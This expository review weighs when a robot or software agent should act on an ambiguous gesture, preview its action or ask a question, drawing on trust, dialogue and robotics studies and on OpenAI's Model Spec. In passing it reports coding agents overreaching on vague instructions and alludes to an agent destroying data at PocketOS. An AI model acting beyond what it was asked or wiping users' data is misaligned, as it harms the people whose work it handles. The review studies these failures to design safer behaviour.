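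After each failure, the robot said nothing, apologised vaguely, or explained exactly what had gone wrong. When it had misplaced or dropped a piece, it paired the exact explanation with an attempt to fix the problem. For misplaced pieces, both kinds of apology kept trust higher than silence did, with no significant difference between them. Misplacing a piece is the failure most like misreading "put it there". A robot that has misread a gesture usually can't explain the error because it hasn't detected one. But it can detect when two candidates were nearly tied, and the result for vague apologies suggests that admitting some doubt as it hands over the bottle could protect trust.

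People may forgive one mistake more easily than two. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), which used construction-style tasks, 90% of participants were willing to let the robot try again after one failure and 63% after two. Trust fell less when the robot failed to deliver something than when it failed to give information. *When Robots Say No* (2025) summarises an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which a robot failed repeatedly. Strategies for repairing trust didn't restore it to its earlier level, although the next failure may have come too soon for them to work.

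The steady ratings in the puzzle experiment are hard to reconcile with the drop from 90% to 63%. The tasks and measures differed. Someone may give a robot the same score after a second failure and still decide to fetch the next thing themselves, so willingness to use the robot again is probably the better measure of the harm a wrong guess does. A misread gesture could have a different effect from both of these results, because a person who pointed loosely may blame their own pointing.

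### What a question costs

One way to measure the burden of a question is to count how many people give up when they reach it. *MINT* (2024) did this with an app for skin conditions that asked users for three photos and put 25 questions on six screens. It used the share of users who left at each screen to measure the burden of the questions there. The measure is rough because people also quit for other reasons, but an editor could use it by recording how often users cancel a request when the agent asks something. A robot could record how often people respond to a question by getting the object themselves.

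Evidence on asking too often comes mainly from text systems. *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020) tested an online system that found a product by asking one question after another. People answered 11 to 21 questions on average, and between 66% and 84% of them found the system helpful. Most continued until they reached the product, but some stopped because they were tired or the questions seemed irrelevant. Answering questions was the whole activity here, so these results are weak evidence of how many questions a person will tolerate while cooking.

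The same study found that 12% to 17% of the answers contradicted the description of the product the person was looking for. An agent that treats every answer as certain will therefore sometimes ask a question and still get the wrong result.

Questions can also make people less careful. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission requests. Anthropic introduced a mode with fewer requests in response to what it calls approval fatigue. The figure alone doesn't show that people have stopped reading the requests, since most may have deserved approval, but users who approve nearly all of them get little practice at refusing.

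*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from an experiment with 180 people. Each participant used a text assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip. Every decision came with a list of firm requirements, and two of the three answers each participant received broke a requirement. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences.

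| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a wrong answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The people who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but their general trust in the assistant was no higher. They were also worst at catching errors close to what the assistant had asked about. In one scenario, the assistant asked whether they wanted to install a smart lock themselves. A faulty answer matched their choice but gave a delivery time of two weeks, when the lock had to be in place within one. People accepted 60% of answers with this kind of error, compared with 43% when the error was in a part of the decision that no question had covered.

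The questions improved the answers, which then matched people's preferences, so the experiment can't separate the effect of feeling understood from the effect of getting a more suitable answer. It compared two questions with none, so it can't show how many would be too many. It still reveals a drawback of asking questions that measuring only the time they take would miss. If marks on a screen work the same way, an agent that asks "two rows or three?" may make its user less likely to notice that it has cleared the rows instead of removing them.

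### How gestures change the costs

Pointing again takes about a second, so a question about a gesture can be easier to answer than one about a typed instruction. This holds only while the person is still there and looking at the objects in question. If a robot drives to the kitchen before it asks "which one?", the person has to get up and follow it to point again. An agent that might need to ask about a gesture should therefore do so early.

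A pointing gesture leaves no record, unlike a typed instruction, which the user can reread to check whether they wrote "two rows" or "three". If a robot brings the wrong bottle, neither it nor the person can check whether the person aimed badly or the robot misread the gesture, so the robot can't learn which error to correct. The robot could help by saying "the olive oil" before setting off, or by saving a picture of the moment with the chosen bottle outlined, though not everyone will want a household robot to keep pictures of them. Marks on a screen are easier to save, but the editing software has to be designed to save them. Otherwise, a loop attached to three table rows may disappear when the rows are deleted.

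People who point are also usually close enough to watch the robot and call out when it reaches for the wrong bottle, whereas a coding agent may work for hours with nobody looking. Obvious mistakes should therefore do less harm with gestures than the tests with coding agents imply. Watching doesn't help people catch mistakes that look right, such as bringing the wrong one of two identical bottles, and the robot can't undo some actions, such as pouring oil into a pan.

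A gesture often supplies the definite target that the worst instructions in UnderSpecBench lacked. Someone who clicks on a file and types "delete this" identifies it as precisely as if they had typed its full path, but someone who points between two bottles could mean either one. Nobody has run the same tests with gestures, so it is unclear whether agents would go wrong as often with a vague gesture as with a phrase like "the old one".

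## Choosing whether to act, preview or ask

Once an agent has a belief about what the user means and a rough idea of how bad each outcome would be, it can compare its options. The simplest comparison is between acting on the best candidate and asking a question first. A little algebra shows why the same amount of doubt can justify a question in one situation but not in another.

### When a question is worth its cost

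Let *p* be the agent's belief in its best candidate, *R* the gain from doing the right thing, *L* the loss from doing the wrong thing and *C* the cost of a question. The gain, loss and cost have to be in the same unit, such as seconds of the user's time. An agent that acts at once can expect, on average,

*pR* − (1 − *p*)*L*

An agent that first asks a question whose answer settles the matter can expect *R* − *C*, because it then always does the right thing but has used some of the user's time. Asking is better when *R* − *C* is the larger number, which simplifies to

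*C* < (1 − *p*)(*R* + *L*)

The right-hand side is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the total loss it causes, which is the gain the user missed plus the harm done. Equivalently, the agent should ask whenever *p* is below 1 − *C*/(*R* + *L*). The table gives this threshold for a gain of 10.

| Loss from a wrong action | Ask below this belief if a question costs 1 | Ask below this belief if a question costs 3 |
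|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 90 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the agent's allowed error rate from one in ten to one in a hundred.

For the two bottles, the agent's belief was 0.54 in the left and 0.46 in the right. If the correct bottle is worth 10, a question costs 1 and a wrong bottle causes no loss, acting is worth 5.4 and asking is worth 9. If a wrong bottle causes a loss of 90, acting is worth −36. Even with no loss, acting is better only if a question costs more than 4.6, almost half the value of the correct bottle. The agent can therefore tell that it should ask here without accurate costs, which it needs only when its belief is near the threshold between acting and asking.

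The robot should still bring the left bottle without asking if the cook would be almost equally happy with either bottle. Suppose the more suitable bottle is worth 10 to the cook and the other is worth 9. A mistake then loses only 1, so a 46% chance of a mistake is an expected loss of 0.46, which is less than the loss of 1 from asking. An agent can therefore be very unsure which candidate the user means and have no reason to ask, if the difference between the outcomes is small enough.

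The rule assumes that the agent always receives the right answer, but users misspeak and speech software mishears them. If the agent is choosing between two candidates and the answer is right with probability *a*, the condition becomes *C* < (*a* − *p*)(*R* + *L*). With answers that are 90% reliable and no loss from a mistake, the threshold in the first row of the table falls from 0.90 to 0.80. With a loss of 90, asking and then acting on the answer would lose 1 on average, so doing nothing would be better. When answers are unreliable and mistakes cause large losses, the agent needs a way to make the action less harmful.

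### Horvitz's two thresholds

The rule also assumes that the user wants something done, but a movement may not be an instruction at all. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) addresses a similar problem in software where either the user or the program can take the lead. Its example is LookOut, an addition to Microsoft's email and calendar program. When someone opened a message, LookOut used the text to estimate the probability that they would want to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked, or filled in an appointment for the user to check.

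Horvitz assigned a value to each combination of action and user intention, then chose the action with the highest expected value. The invented values below are for a robot watching someone who may or may not be asking for a bottle.

| | The person wants it | The person doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch it | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 |

With these values, the robot should do nothing if the probability of a request is below 0.22, ask if it is between 0.22 and 0.89, and fetch the bottle if it is higher. If someone reaches for a bottle while remarking that it is nearly empty, the probability would probably be in the lowest range. If the person is busy and a needless question has a value of only 0.6, the robot should ask only between 0.36 and 0.86. It then does nothing in some cases where it would have asked, and fetches the bottle in others.

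Horvitz expected the values to change with the situation. The threshold for acting rises when someone is concentrating on another task, because an unwanted action then does more harm, and falls when they are in a hurry, because doing nothing does more harm. Users could also set the two thresholds directly, without putting a value on each outcome. A household robot could offer the same setting.

Timing also affected the value of a question. Horvitz found that people reading longer messages took longer to want scheduling help, so LookOut waited longer before offering it. An agent that has heard "put this" has a similar reason to wait before asking, because the speaker may be about to point again.

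### Planning more than one question

When an agent can ask several questions, the value of the first depends on what it could ask next. Whitney, Rosen and colleagues accounted for this in a robot that hands people objects from a table (*Reducing Errors in Object-Fetching Interactions through Social Feedback*, 2017). Their system, FETCH-POMDP, can't directly observe which item the person wants, so it updates its belief from the person's words, pointing and answers. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, including the reward from later actions.

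| Robot's action | Reward |
|---|---|
| Pick the right item | +10 |
| Pick a wrong item | −12.5 |
| Point at an item and ask "this one?" | −6 |
| Wait | −1 |

The researchers first set the penalties to match the number of seconds each action took, then adjusted them in simulations and a small pilot study. Under the simple rule, these rewards would justify asking a question that resolved the ambiguity whenever the robot gave its best candidate a probability below 0.73.

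But asking "this one?" is certain to identify the item only when two are left. Suppose four items are equally likely and the answers are reliable. Picking one at random is worth −6.9, and asking once before picking is worth −7.3, so a robot that considered only a single question would guess. If it can keep asking until it knows, asking is worth −3.5, clearly better than guessing. FETCH-POMDP planned two actions ahead, which kept it fast enough for conversation.

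In the user study, sixteen people stood in front of a Baxter robot and used speech and pointing to request items from a list. The table held two identical bowls, two identical markers and two identical spoons. For half of the participants, the items were 45 cm apart and the person stood 1.22 m away. For the other half, matching items lay next to each other, 15 cm apart, and the person stood 3.2 m away, which made their pointing much harder to read. Each person made 18 requests to a robot that never asked questions, 18 to one that used FETCH-POMDP, and 18 to one that always asked at least one question and kept asking until it was 95% confident.

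| FETCH-POMDP compared with | Items close together | Items far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Never asking | 11.1% more accurate, no reliable difference in time | No reliable difference |
| Always asking | 1.05 seconds faster, no reliable difference in accuracy | 3.28 seconds faster, no reliable difference in accuracy |

When the items were far apart, all three policies were more than 97% accurate, so the compulsory question only added time. When the items were close together, the robot that never asked made more mistakes and was not reliably faster. It could even be slow, because when it was unsure it could only wait for more evidence, and the person often didn't realise that it needed any.

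The researchers had expected the robot that always asked to be the most accurate when items were crowded together, but its average accuracy was slightly lower than FETCH-POMDP's. The gap could be due to chance, but the researchers saw a likely cause during the trials, when the speech software repeatedly transcribed "yes" as "hand". FETCH-POMDP's calculations assumed that a person would almost always answer truthfully and that the robot would understand the answer. Speech recognition has improved since then, so asking is less risky, but a robot could still misrecognize answers in a noisy kitchen.

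The study shows that selective questions can save time and prevent errors. It can't show whether −12.5 was a sensible penalty for a mistake, because the participants had no use for the items and lost nothing when they got the wrong one. Six of the sixteen also came away believing that the robot understood phrases such as "to the left of". It didn't, but its questions had corrected the misunderstandings well enough to hide this.

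### A rule that ignores the harm of a mistake

Lu and colleagues' MIGU, which combines an eye-and-finger model with a VLM's word scores, uses a simpler rule. The robot may ask at most one yes-or-no question, about a feature such as colour, size or position. It first keeps only the smallest set of top candidates whose probabilities add up to at least 90%, and rescales those probabilities. It then compares the value of acting immediately, *pR*, with the expected value of acting after the answer minus a penalty for asking.

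With two candidates, asking about any feature that distinguishes them identifies the target, so the robot asks when *C* < (1 − *p*)*R*, which is the basic rule with *L* set to zero. In the trial where MIGU gave two bottles probabilities of 0.54 and 0.41, it dropped the remaining 5% and rescaled the two to about 0.57 and 0.43. It would therefore ask if the penalty for asking, *C*, were less than 43% of *R*, the reward for success.

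With three candidates, one answer may still leave two possible. Suppose their probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the robot asks whether the first is right. If the answer is no, it picks the second, so it will be right 80% of the time overall. The question is therefore worth 0.3*R*, compared with 0.5*R* for one that always identified the right candidate.

This calculation assigns no penalty to a wrong action, so the robot would ask equally often whether a mistake meant a second trip to the shelf or vinegar in the pan. A designer could subtract the expected loss, (1 − *p*)*L*, from the value of acting, but would also need to raise the cut-off as the loss grows. With the cut-off at 0.90, the robot drops all other candidates when the best one has a probability of 0.91 and treats the choice as certain, so it doesn't ask, even though a loss of 90 calls for questions up to 0.99.

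Lu and colleagues tested the rule on a wheeled humanoid robot with eight tasks, three times each. The robot reached a correct plan in 20 of 24 trials (83.3%) without questions and 22 of 24 (91.7%) with them. A difference of two trials could easily be chance. The result fits the larger user study by Whitney and colleagues, but the test measured only planning success, not the time and effort the questions took.

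### Options between acting and asking

An agent can look again, show what it is about to do and wait, take a first step it can reverse, or act in a way the user can undo. Each option changes a different part of the calculation.

Looking again may raise *p* without involving the user. Suppose a look carries a penalty *k* and settles the matter with probability *s*, and the agent asks, at a penalty *C*, only if the look fails. Looking first is better than asking at once when *k* < *sC*. If stepping to one side has a penalty of 0.2 and a 30% chance of revealing where the arm points, it is worth trying before asking a question with a penalty of 1. If the robot can already see clearly that the arm points at the gap between the bottles, *s* is close to zero and it should ask.

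Showing the target lets the user correct the agent easily. Whitney's robot combined this with a question. According to Brown University's *Robot uses social feedback to fetch objects intelligently* (2017), it hovered its gripper over its best guess when it was unsure and handed over the object when its certainty was high. Hovering works only if the user can tell what the gripper is over. The researchers kept items at least 15 cm apart because the robot's pointing would have been unclear if they were closer together, so for two bottles that almost touch, a robot may have to touch one or name it. LookOut had a less obtrusive preview in its manual mode, where a red tick on its icon could show that it would have acted, and the user could hold the cursor over the icon to see what it would have done.

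An agent that previews an action needs a rule for what to do if the user doesn't reply. LookOut withdrew its question if it got no reply within a time that depended on how likely it was that the user wanted help. A robot might reasonably treat silence as permission to pick up a bottle, since it can put the bottle back, but an agent about to empty a folder should not.

A reversible first step lets the agent make progress before it knows exactly what the person meant. The best first steps are useful under every interpretation. A robot can clear a path to the shelf whichever bottle the person wants, and it can carry both bottles to the table if its hands are free. In an editor, the agent can move rows to a holding area, which makes the table look as it would after deletion but allows the rows to be restored.

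Undo reduces the loss *L* only until the user sends the table to the accountant. An agent can therefore treat deleted rows as pending and ask about them when the user tries to send the file. Any backup must also be out of the agent's reach, unlike those at PocketOS.

### Applying the options to the table rows

For a loose loop around two and a half rows, with a shared status that favoured three, the agent believed there was an 80% chance that the user meant two rows and a 20% chance that they meant three. The comparison below gives the right deletion a value of 10 and subtracts 1 for asking a question. It subtracts 0.2 for the delay of a preview that highlights the two rows, and another 1 if the preview has to be corrected. An unnoticed error subtracts 40 if the editor destroys the rows and 5 if it keeps them in a holding area. All of these values are invented.

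| Option | Expected value if rows are destroyed | Expected value if rows are kept |
|---|---|---|
| Delete two rows at once | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| Ask "two rows or three?" | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Preview, user catches 90% of errors | 8.6 | 9.3 |
| Preview, user catches 61% of errors | 5.8 | 8.5 |

A preview is better than a question only if the user looks at it. Users would have to catch at least 94% of errors for the preview to be the better choice if the editor destroys the rows, or at least 79% if it keeps them in a holding area. A holding area therefore works well with a preview, because it makes approving the preview without reading it less serious.

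The 61% comes from Zheng and colleagues' experiment with text, for people who had not answered any questions first. Users may well catch more errors when a preview highlights two rows and they wanted three, but it isn't safe to assume a figure close to 100% without testing.

A sensible editor would grey out the two rows, label them "2 rows will be removed", and put a small button beside the third row to add it. The label makes clear that the agent will remove the rows, not just clear them. The rows would stay in the holding area until the user sent or exported the table. If the user seemed to be clearing a form, the agent should ask about the action instead.

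### Which default to use

Designers often want a simpler policy than a calculation, and four are common enough to compare.

Acting on the best interpretation suits most everyday instructions. People expect a listener to use the context, and when the items in Whitney's study were far apart, the robot gained nothing by asking first. But an agent that always acts on the best interpretation does so even when it is only slightly better than the next. It treats a belief of 0.54 the same as one of 0.99, which made the robot less accurate in the crowded layout.

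Taking the narrowest reading means, for example, deleting two rows when the user may have meant three. If that is wrong, the user can usually fix it easily by deleting the third row, whereas a row deleted by mistake may be hard to recover. The narrowest reading also guards against the overreach that Ji and colleagues found in coding agents. Horvitz similarly recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly. When LookOut could not determine the exact time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user.

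However, the smallest selection isn't always the safest. If someone loops two and a half rows and types "keep only these", the narrowest selection deletes the most data. An agent should therefore choose the reading that changes the least, regardless of how much it selects. Choosing the narrowest selection also doesn't help with the two bottles, since neither is narrower than the other. And it can leave a job half done without the user realising, as when two of three cancelled orders disappear and the third stays in the total.

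Asking whenever there is doubt is useful because the user knows the answer. The agent also doesn't have to estimate how bad each outcome would be, which makes this approach attractive when its probabilities are unreliable. But almost every gesture leaves some doubt, so the designer still needs a threshold for how much doubt justifies a question. If the threshold is too low, users tire of the questions. Asking more questions also doesn't guarantee greater accuracy, as the results for the robot that always asked show.

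Weighing possible gains and losses leads to the same choice as each of the other policies in the cases where that policy works. The agent acts when it is confident and a mistake would do little harm, takes a smaller step when that loses little, and asks when a mistake would do serious harm. But somebody has to supply the numbers, and an overconfident model can make the calculation worse than a fixed rule. With a threshold of 0.90, an agent as overconfident as the VLM in the puzzle study would usually act, and gain 5.3 on average when asking would have gained 9. The accuracy of the agent's *p* therefore matters as much as the rule that uses it.

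The cost-based rule is still the best of the four because it works with rough inputs. A designer can sort actions into a few classes, such as those the user can undo with one key, those that take work to reverse and permanent ones, and set a threshold for each. Fixing the classes in advance also avoids relying on the model to detect the stakes, which the coding agents in UnderSpecBench hardly did. If the agent has no reliable probability estimate and the action would destroy something, it should choose the interpretation that changes the least and show the user what it has not done.

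### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, comes close to weighing the possible harm from a misunderstanding, but it gives no calculation. When a user's intent is unclear, the model should give "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can", state its assumptions, and ask questions where appropriate. When it is acting as an agent, it should be more cautious and keep the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding low.

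OpenAI also says its models should avoid trivial questions and assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want. Users who have to confirm every small step may get into the habit of approving everything. To prevent this, OpenAI wants the agent and user to agree in advance on what the agent may do, what side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and check. For example, a user who has allowed an editor to delete rows but not whole tables has already ruled out some readings of a loosely drawn loop.

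When an action has side effects, OpenAI prefers steps the model can reverse itself over ones the user would have to reverse. It suggests backing up data and doing a trial run before anything permanent. In one example, a user asks the model to unsubscribe them from newsletters they don't read and delete old promotional emails. In the recommended reply, the model offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. This request is typed and fairly clear, but the same response would suit a user who circles some messages and adds "delete these".

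OpenAI also says that if the user may have made a mistake, such as leaving out a "not", the model should lean towards checking before it does anything with serious consequences. Someone who points at one bottle while naming another may have made a similar mistake. OpenAI does not let images or quoted text instruct the model by themselves, so an agent should ignore a colleague's "delete these" in a screenshot. The user's own marks may also reach the model as part of an image. Their authority presumably comes from the typed words that refer to them, which is another reason for an editor to record who drew what.

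OpenAI replaced this version in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents a document organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI seems to have kept its general approach to gaps in instructions, which *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as filling in details without supervision while carefully controlling real-world effects.

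*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new versions of the spec. Under the new version, as Mowshowitz summarises it, a model facing an ambiguous request should cover all the plausible readings if it can, and otherwise ask or offer a safer alternative. It should also check when it expects that the user might not endorse the request after thinking about it. Users can now explicitly override the rule on controlling side effects, which nobody could override before. Mowshowitz regrets this, though it may change little, given what users could already do.

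Mowshowitz also contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue. Rules are easier to test, since a developer can check whether an agent archived the emails or deleted them. But rules need examples that show how to decide close cases, and he complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons. Those examples teach a model little about how to handle a close case such as a loop that takes in 45% of a row.

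## Choosing the question to ask

An agent that decides to ask must also choose its question, because "Which one?" and "The green one?" take about the same time to say but can leave the agent with very different amounts of doubt. A robot in front of a shelf of bottles could use any of five forms of question.

| Form | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | "Which one do you want?" | The reply may be another "that one" |
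| Yes or no about one candidate | "The green bottle?" | A "no" can leave several candidates |
| List of options | "The green one or the brown one?" | Long lists are tiring, and the right option may be missing |
| Distinguishing feature | "What colour is it?" | The person may not know the answer |
| Pointing back or highlighting | The robot points at a bottle, or a headset lights it up | The person may misread the robot's gesture |

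Pointing back usually accompanies another form, as when a robot points at a bottle and asks "this one?"

### How much doubt a question removes

Suppose the shelf holds four bottles of the same size, and the person's gesture and words have led the robot to the beliefs below.

| Bottle | Belief | Colour | Material | Best-before date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | Green | Glass | March |
| B | 0.3 | Brown | Plastic | May |
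| C | 0.2 | Clear | Plastic | June |
| D | 0.1 | Clear | Glass | August |

The usual measure of doubt is entropy, in bits:

*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely candidates. Four equally likely bottles would give 2 bits of uncertainty, and the beliefs in the table give 1.85.

The information gain of a question is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy after it. If the robot asks about colour, "green" or "brown" identifies the object, leaving no entropy. The answer "clear" has a probability of 0.3 and leaves C twice as likely as D, which is an entropy of 0.92 bits. The average entropy after the answer is 0.3 × 0.92 = 0.28 bits, so the information gain is 1.85 − 0.28 = 1.57 bits.

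| Question | Bits removed | Chance of then picking the right bottle |
|---|---|---|
| "What size is it?" | 0 | 40% |
| "Is it D?" | 0.47 | 50% |
| "Is it A?" | 0.97 | 70% |
| "Glass or plastic?" | 1.00 | 70% |
| "What colour is it?" | 1.57 | 90% |
| "What's the best-before date?" | 1.85 | 100% |

*Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) uses this calculation to choose which visible feature a robot should ask about. It treats all candidates as equally likely, which is reasonable for "bring me a drink" but ignores the evidence from a gesture. With equal probabilities, "Is it A?" would remove only 0.81 bits of uncertainty, clearly less than "Glass or plastic?" Pointing makes A the most likely candidate, so the two questions become nearly equal. *A Model-Agnostic Approach for Semantically Driven Disambiguation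 in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) describes a system that uses unequal probabilities and skips the question if no feature would reduce the doubt.

### When the best question is hard to answer

The best-before date ranks first in the table, but a cook across the room can't read it and probably doesn't remember it. If the cook answers "I don't know" half the time, asking about the date removes only 0.92 bits of doubt on average, half as much as if the cook always knew, and colour is the better question. The cook would have to know the date at least 85% of the time for it to be a better question than colour.

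To measure which features people find easy, Terashima and colleagues had 1,200 people look at a picture of an object, close the picture, and rank the object's features by how memorable and useful they were for identifying it. Printed text came first for books, drinks and packaged treats, and colour came first for cups and bins. For stuffed animals, which had no text, shape came first. Size came last for every kind of object, and material second to last.

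Their robot asks about the feature with the highest information gain and uses this ranking to break ties. In a test with photographs, one such question identified the right object 88.5% of the time. Gemini 3.0 Pro's success rate was 79.4% when it wrote its own question freely and 73.7% when it had to choose a single feature to ask about. People found Gemini's single-feature questions easier to answer than its free ones, even though they worked less well. The researchers didn't test information gain without the ranking, so it's unclear how much the ranking added. They also chose scenes in which one good question could be enough to identify the object.

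If the ranking only breaks ties, the robot would still ask about the date whenever that question removed slightly more doubt than the one about colour. A better method includes the chance of a poor answer in the calculation. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) does this for robots that learn people's preferences by asking them to compare two movements. An earlier method could pick two movements that the person liked equally, so they couldn't choose confidently. The newer one weighs what a correct answer would reveal against the person's ability to give it. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) reviews related systems that let people answer "about equal" instead of forcing a choice.

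### Lists or yes-or-no questions

Roboticists often cite a finding from *Miscommunication Recovery in Physically Situated Dialogue* (Marge and Rudnicky, 2015) that people want a robot to list the options even when a yes-or-no question would be more efficient. In the study, 30 people wrote what a search-and-rescue robot should say after commands such as "move to the table". When there were two possible tables, 74% of the responses listed both options ("Should I go to the small or big table?"), 14% asked about one of them and 12% asked an open question. The researchers had expected yes-or-no questions in these cases because they are shorter and limit the reply.

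The participants wrote questions but did not have to answer any. The instructions also ruled out a bare "which one?", so the study provides little evidence about how lists compare with open questions.

Williams, Yazdani and colleagues (2018), in *Dempster-Shafer theoretic resolution of referential ambiguity*, tested that comparison. Thirty people imagined telling a robot to "pick up the mug" and chose between a list of every mug and "Which mug would you like?" With two mugs, 70% chose the list. Only 20% did with three mugs, and 7% to 13% did with four to six. The experiment did not include yes-or-no questions about a single mug, so Marge and Rudnicky's result is still the only support for the claim about efficiency.

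Williams and colleagues also found that 80% of participants preferred "Would you like the red mug or the green mug?" to "Do you mean the red mug or the green mug?" The first wording shows the robot has understood that the person wants a mug, but it is also more polite. Two of the 30 people preferred a deliberately absurd sentence beginning "I have an intention to know", so a few answers may have been careless.

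People in a live conversation asked very different questions. In *Decision-Theoretic Question Generation for Situated Reference Resolution* (Gervits, Kadomatsu and colleagues, 2021), 22 people controlled a virtual robot and put away tools with invented names, such as "megaband module", while typing questions to a commander. Half of what they typed was "what" or "where" questions, 15% was yes-or-no questions, and only 3% was questions that listed options. Someone who doesn't know what a megaband module looks like can't list the likely ones, which probably explains much of the difference. Participants needed 1.72 questions on average to settle each ambiguity. They asked about colour more than any other feature, even though only half of the tool types varied in colour.

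In *ProCompNav* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2026), all 20 participants preferred yes-or-no questions to open ones. They took a median of 2.69 seconds to answer yes-or-no questions and 9.25 seconds to answer open ones, but they answered the former by pressing a button and the latter by typing. Speaking the answers would reduce this difference, since 89% of the typed answers were three words or fewer.

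These studies suggest naming both candidates when there are only two, as with the two bottles. When there are more, the robot can ask about a feature and name its values, such as "The green one, the brown one or a clear one?" This covers four bottles with three short options. The evidence on offering three options is mixed. Terashima and colleagues' participants found such questions easiest, but most of Williams and colleagues' participants did not want three mugs listed. The first group's view is more relevant because they answered the questions themselves. If one bottle already seems much more likely than the others, asking "This one?" is quicker.

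### What one question achieved in a mock home

Oyama and colleagues tested their household robot system, MIEL, in a mock home with 114 mapped objects. A person pointed and spoke 30 requests, each in three versions with less and less detail, for 90 in total. GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, received the five most likely objects and either chose one or asked a single question. For comparison, a person stood in the robot's place and guessed, then asked a question and guessed again.

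| Request | Robot, no question | Robot, one question | Person, no question | Person, one question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bring me that stuffed pig" | 53% | 63% | 97% | 100% |
| "Bring me that doll" | 40% | 60% | 93% | 100% |
| "Bring me that" | 13% | 37% | 67% | 93% |
| All 90 | 36% | 53% | 86% | 98% |

Questions helped most when the words gave the least information. They also helped people far more than they helped the robot. Asking corrected 11 of the 13 mistakes that people made without it, but reduced the robot's 58 mistakes by only 16.

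One reason is that the robot often had the wrong candidates. When it asked no question, the right object was outside its top five for 29% of all requests and 53% of the "bring me that" requests. Oyama and colleagues partly allowed for this by adding the answer to the original request and searching all the objects again if doubt remained. The robot also followed the line from eye to wrist, which had the largest error of the lines He and colleagues compared. The people, in contrast, could probably see where the speaker was looking.

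The other reason was the question GPT-4o chose. When the request named no kind of object, it repeatedly asked, "What is the object used for?" MIEL allowed only one question per request, so the repetition must have been across requests. If the leading candidates are a mug, a glass and a paper cup, the answer "drinking" doesn't help the robot choose between them. Current models probably write better questions than GPT-4o, but with any model, an agent can guard against this failure by predicting the answer for each candidate before asking and dropping the question if the answers are all the same.

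### Pointing back and highlighting

When a robot can't describe the difference between two identical bottles, it can point at one. *Mixed Reality as a Bidirectional Communication Interface for Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosen, Whitney and colleagues, 2020) compares pointing with highlighting the object in a headset. The paper's planning system, the Physio-Virtual Deixis POMDP, builds on the earlier FETCH-POMDP. It uses speech, pointing and gaze to decide whether to ask a question and how to ask it.

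Eighty people stood 2 m from a table that held three identical markers, two identical glasses and a rubber duck. Everyone wore a headset that tracked their gaze, and each person made 18 requests to one of three robots. The first robot never asked questions, the second could ask by looking or pointing at an item, and the third could ask by showing a sphere over the item in the headset.

| How the robot asked | Right item | Average time |
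|---|---|---|
| It never asked | 72% | 7.6 seconds |
| Looking or pointing | 82% | 8.1 seconds |
| Highlighting in the headset | 93% | 5.1 seconds |

Highlighting an item with a sphere was more accurate than looking or pointing at it, and 1.6 times as fast. The sphere appears at once, while a robot needs time to move its arm. The robot looked at items that stood well apart and pointed at crowded ones, because a look is quicker but harder to read. The results combine looking and pointing, so they don't show which one people misread. People rated the robots that asked questions as more usable and trustworthy than the one that never asked, but they didn't rate highlighting reliably higher than looking or pointing.

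Few people will put on a headset for a small request, such as asking for olive oil, but a projector can mark the real object without one. Rosen and colleagues cite an experiment by Sibirtseva and colleagues in which a projector was more accurate and more popular than a headset. In *ProjecTA* (2026), a robot guide projected arrows and highlights onto the equipment it was explaining. Some visitors found the robot's pointing imprecise and followed only the projection. Highlighting in an editor requires no extra equipment.

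An agent can also highlight several candidates at once. *Uncertain Pointer* (Tsai, Tacconi et al., 2026) describes two ways to do this in augmented reality. The agent can give each object its own colour or letter, which suits a spoken answer because the user can say "the pink one" even when the objects are identical. It can also make the more likely objects brighter or their markers larger, which suits another gesture because it shows the user which way to move their finger or gaze.

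### Making the robot's own gesture clear

A robot with only an arm can still point more clearly than it would by aiming straight at the object. Holladay and Dragan (2014), in *Legible Robot Pointing*, treat a pointing finger as a torch that throws rays in a range of directions. A gesture has a low cost *C* for an object if many rays near the centre of the beam reach it and the robot doesn't have to move far. The model then estimates how likely an observer is to choose the intended object:

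probability of the intended object = *e*^(−*C* of that object) / sum of *e*^(−*C*) over all the objects

The clearest gesture is the one most likely to make the observer pick the intended object, which may not be the gesture with the lowest cost for that object. Suppose aiming straight at the left bottle has a cost of 0.2 for that bottle and 0.4 for the one beside it, so the observer picks the left bottle with a probability of 0.55. Moving the hand round to the far side raises the costs to 0.3 and 0.9. The probability rises to 0.65 because the cost increases much more for the neighbouring bottle than for the left one.

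The term for arm effort is the same for every object, so it cancels out of the probability. A robot that follows the formula will therefore reach as far as it can for a tiny gain in clarity, unless the designer limits its movement.

In the main study, 80 people each saw one picture of a robot pointing at one of two objects and guessed which one. Those who saw the gesture chosen for clarity were right significantly more often, and were more confident when they were right. The direct gesture was much harder to read from one side of the robot than from the other, while the clearer gesture worked about equally well from both.

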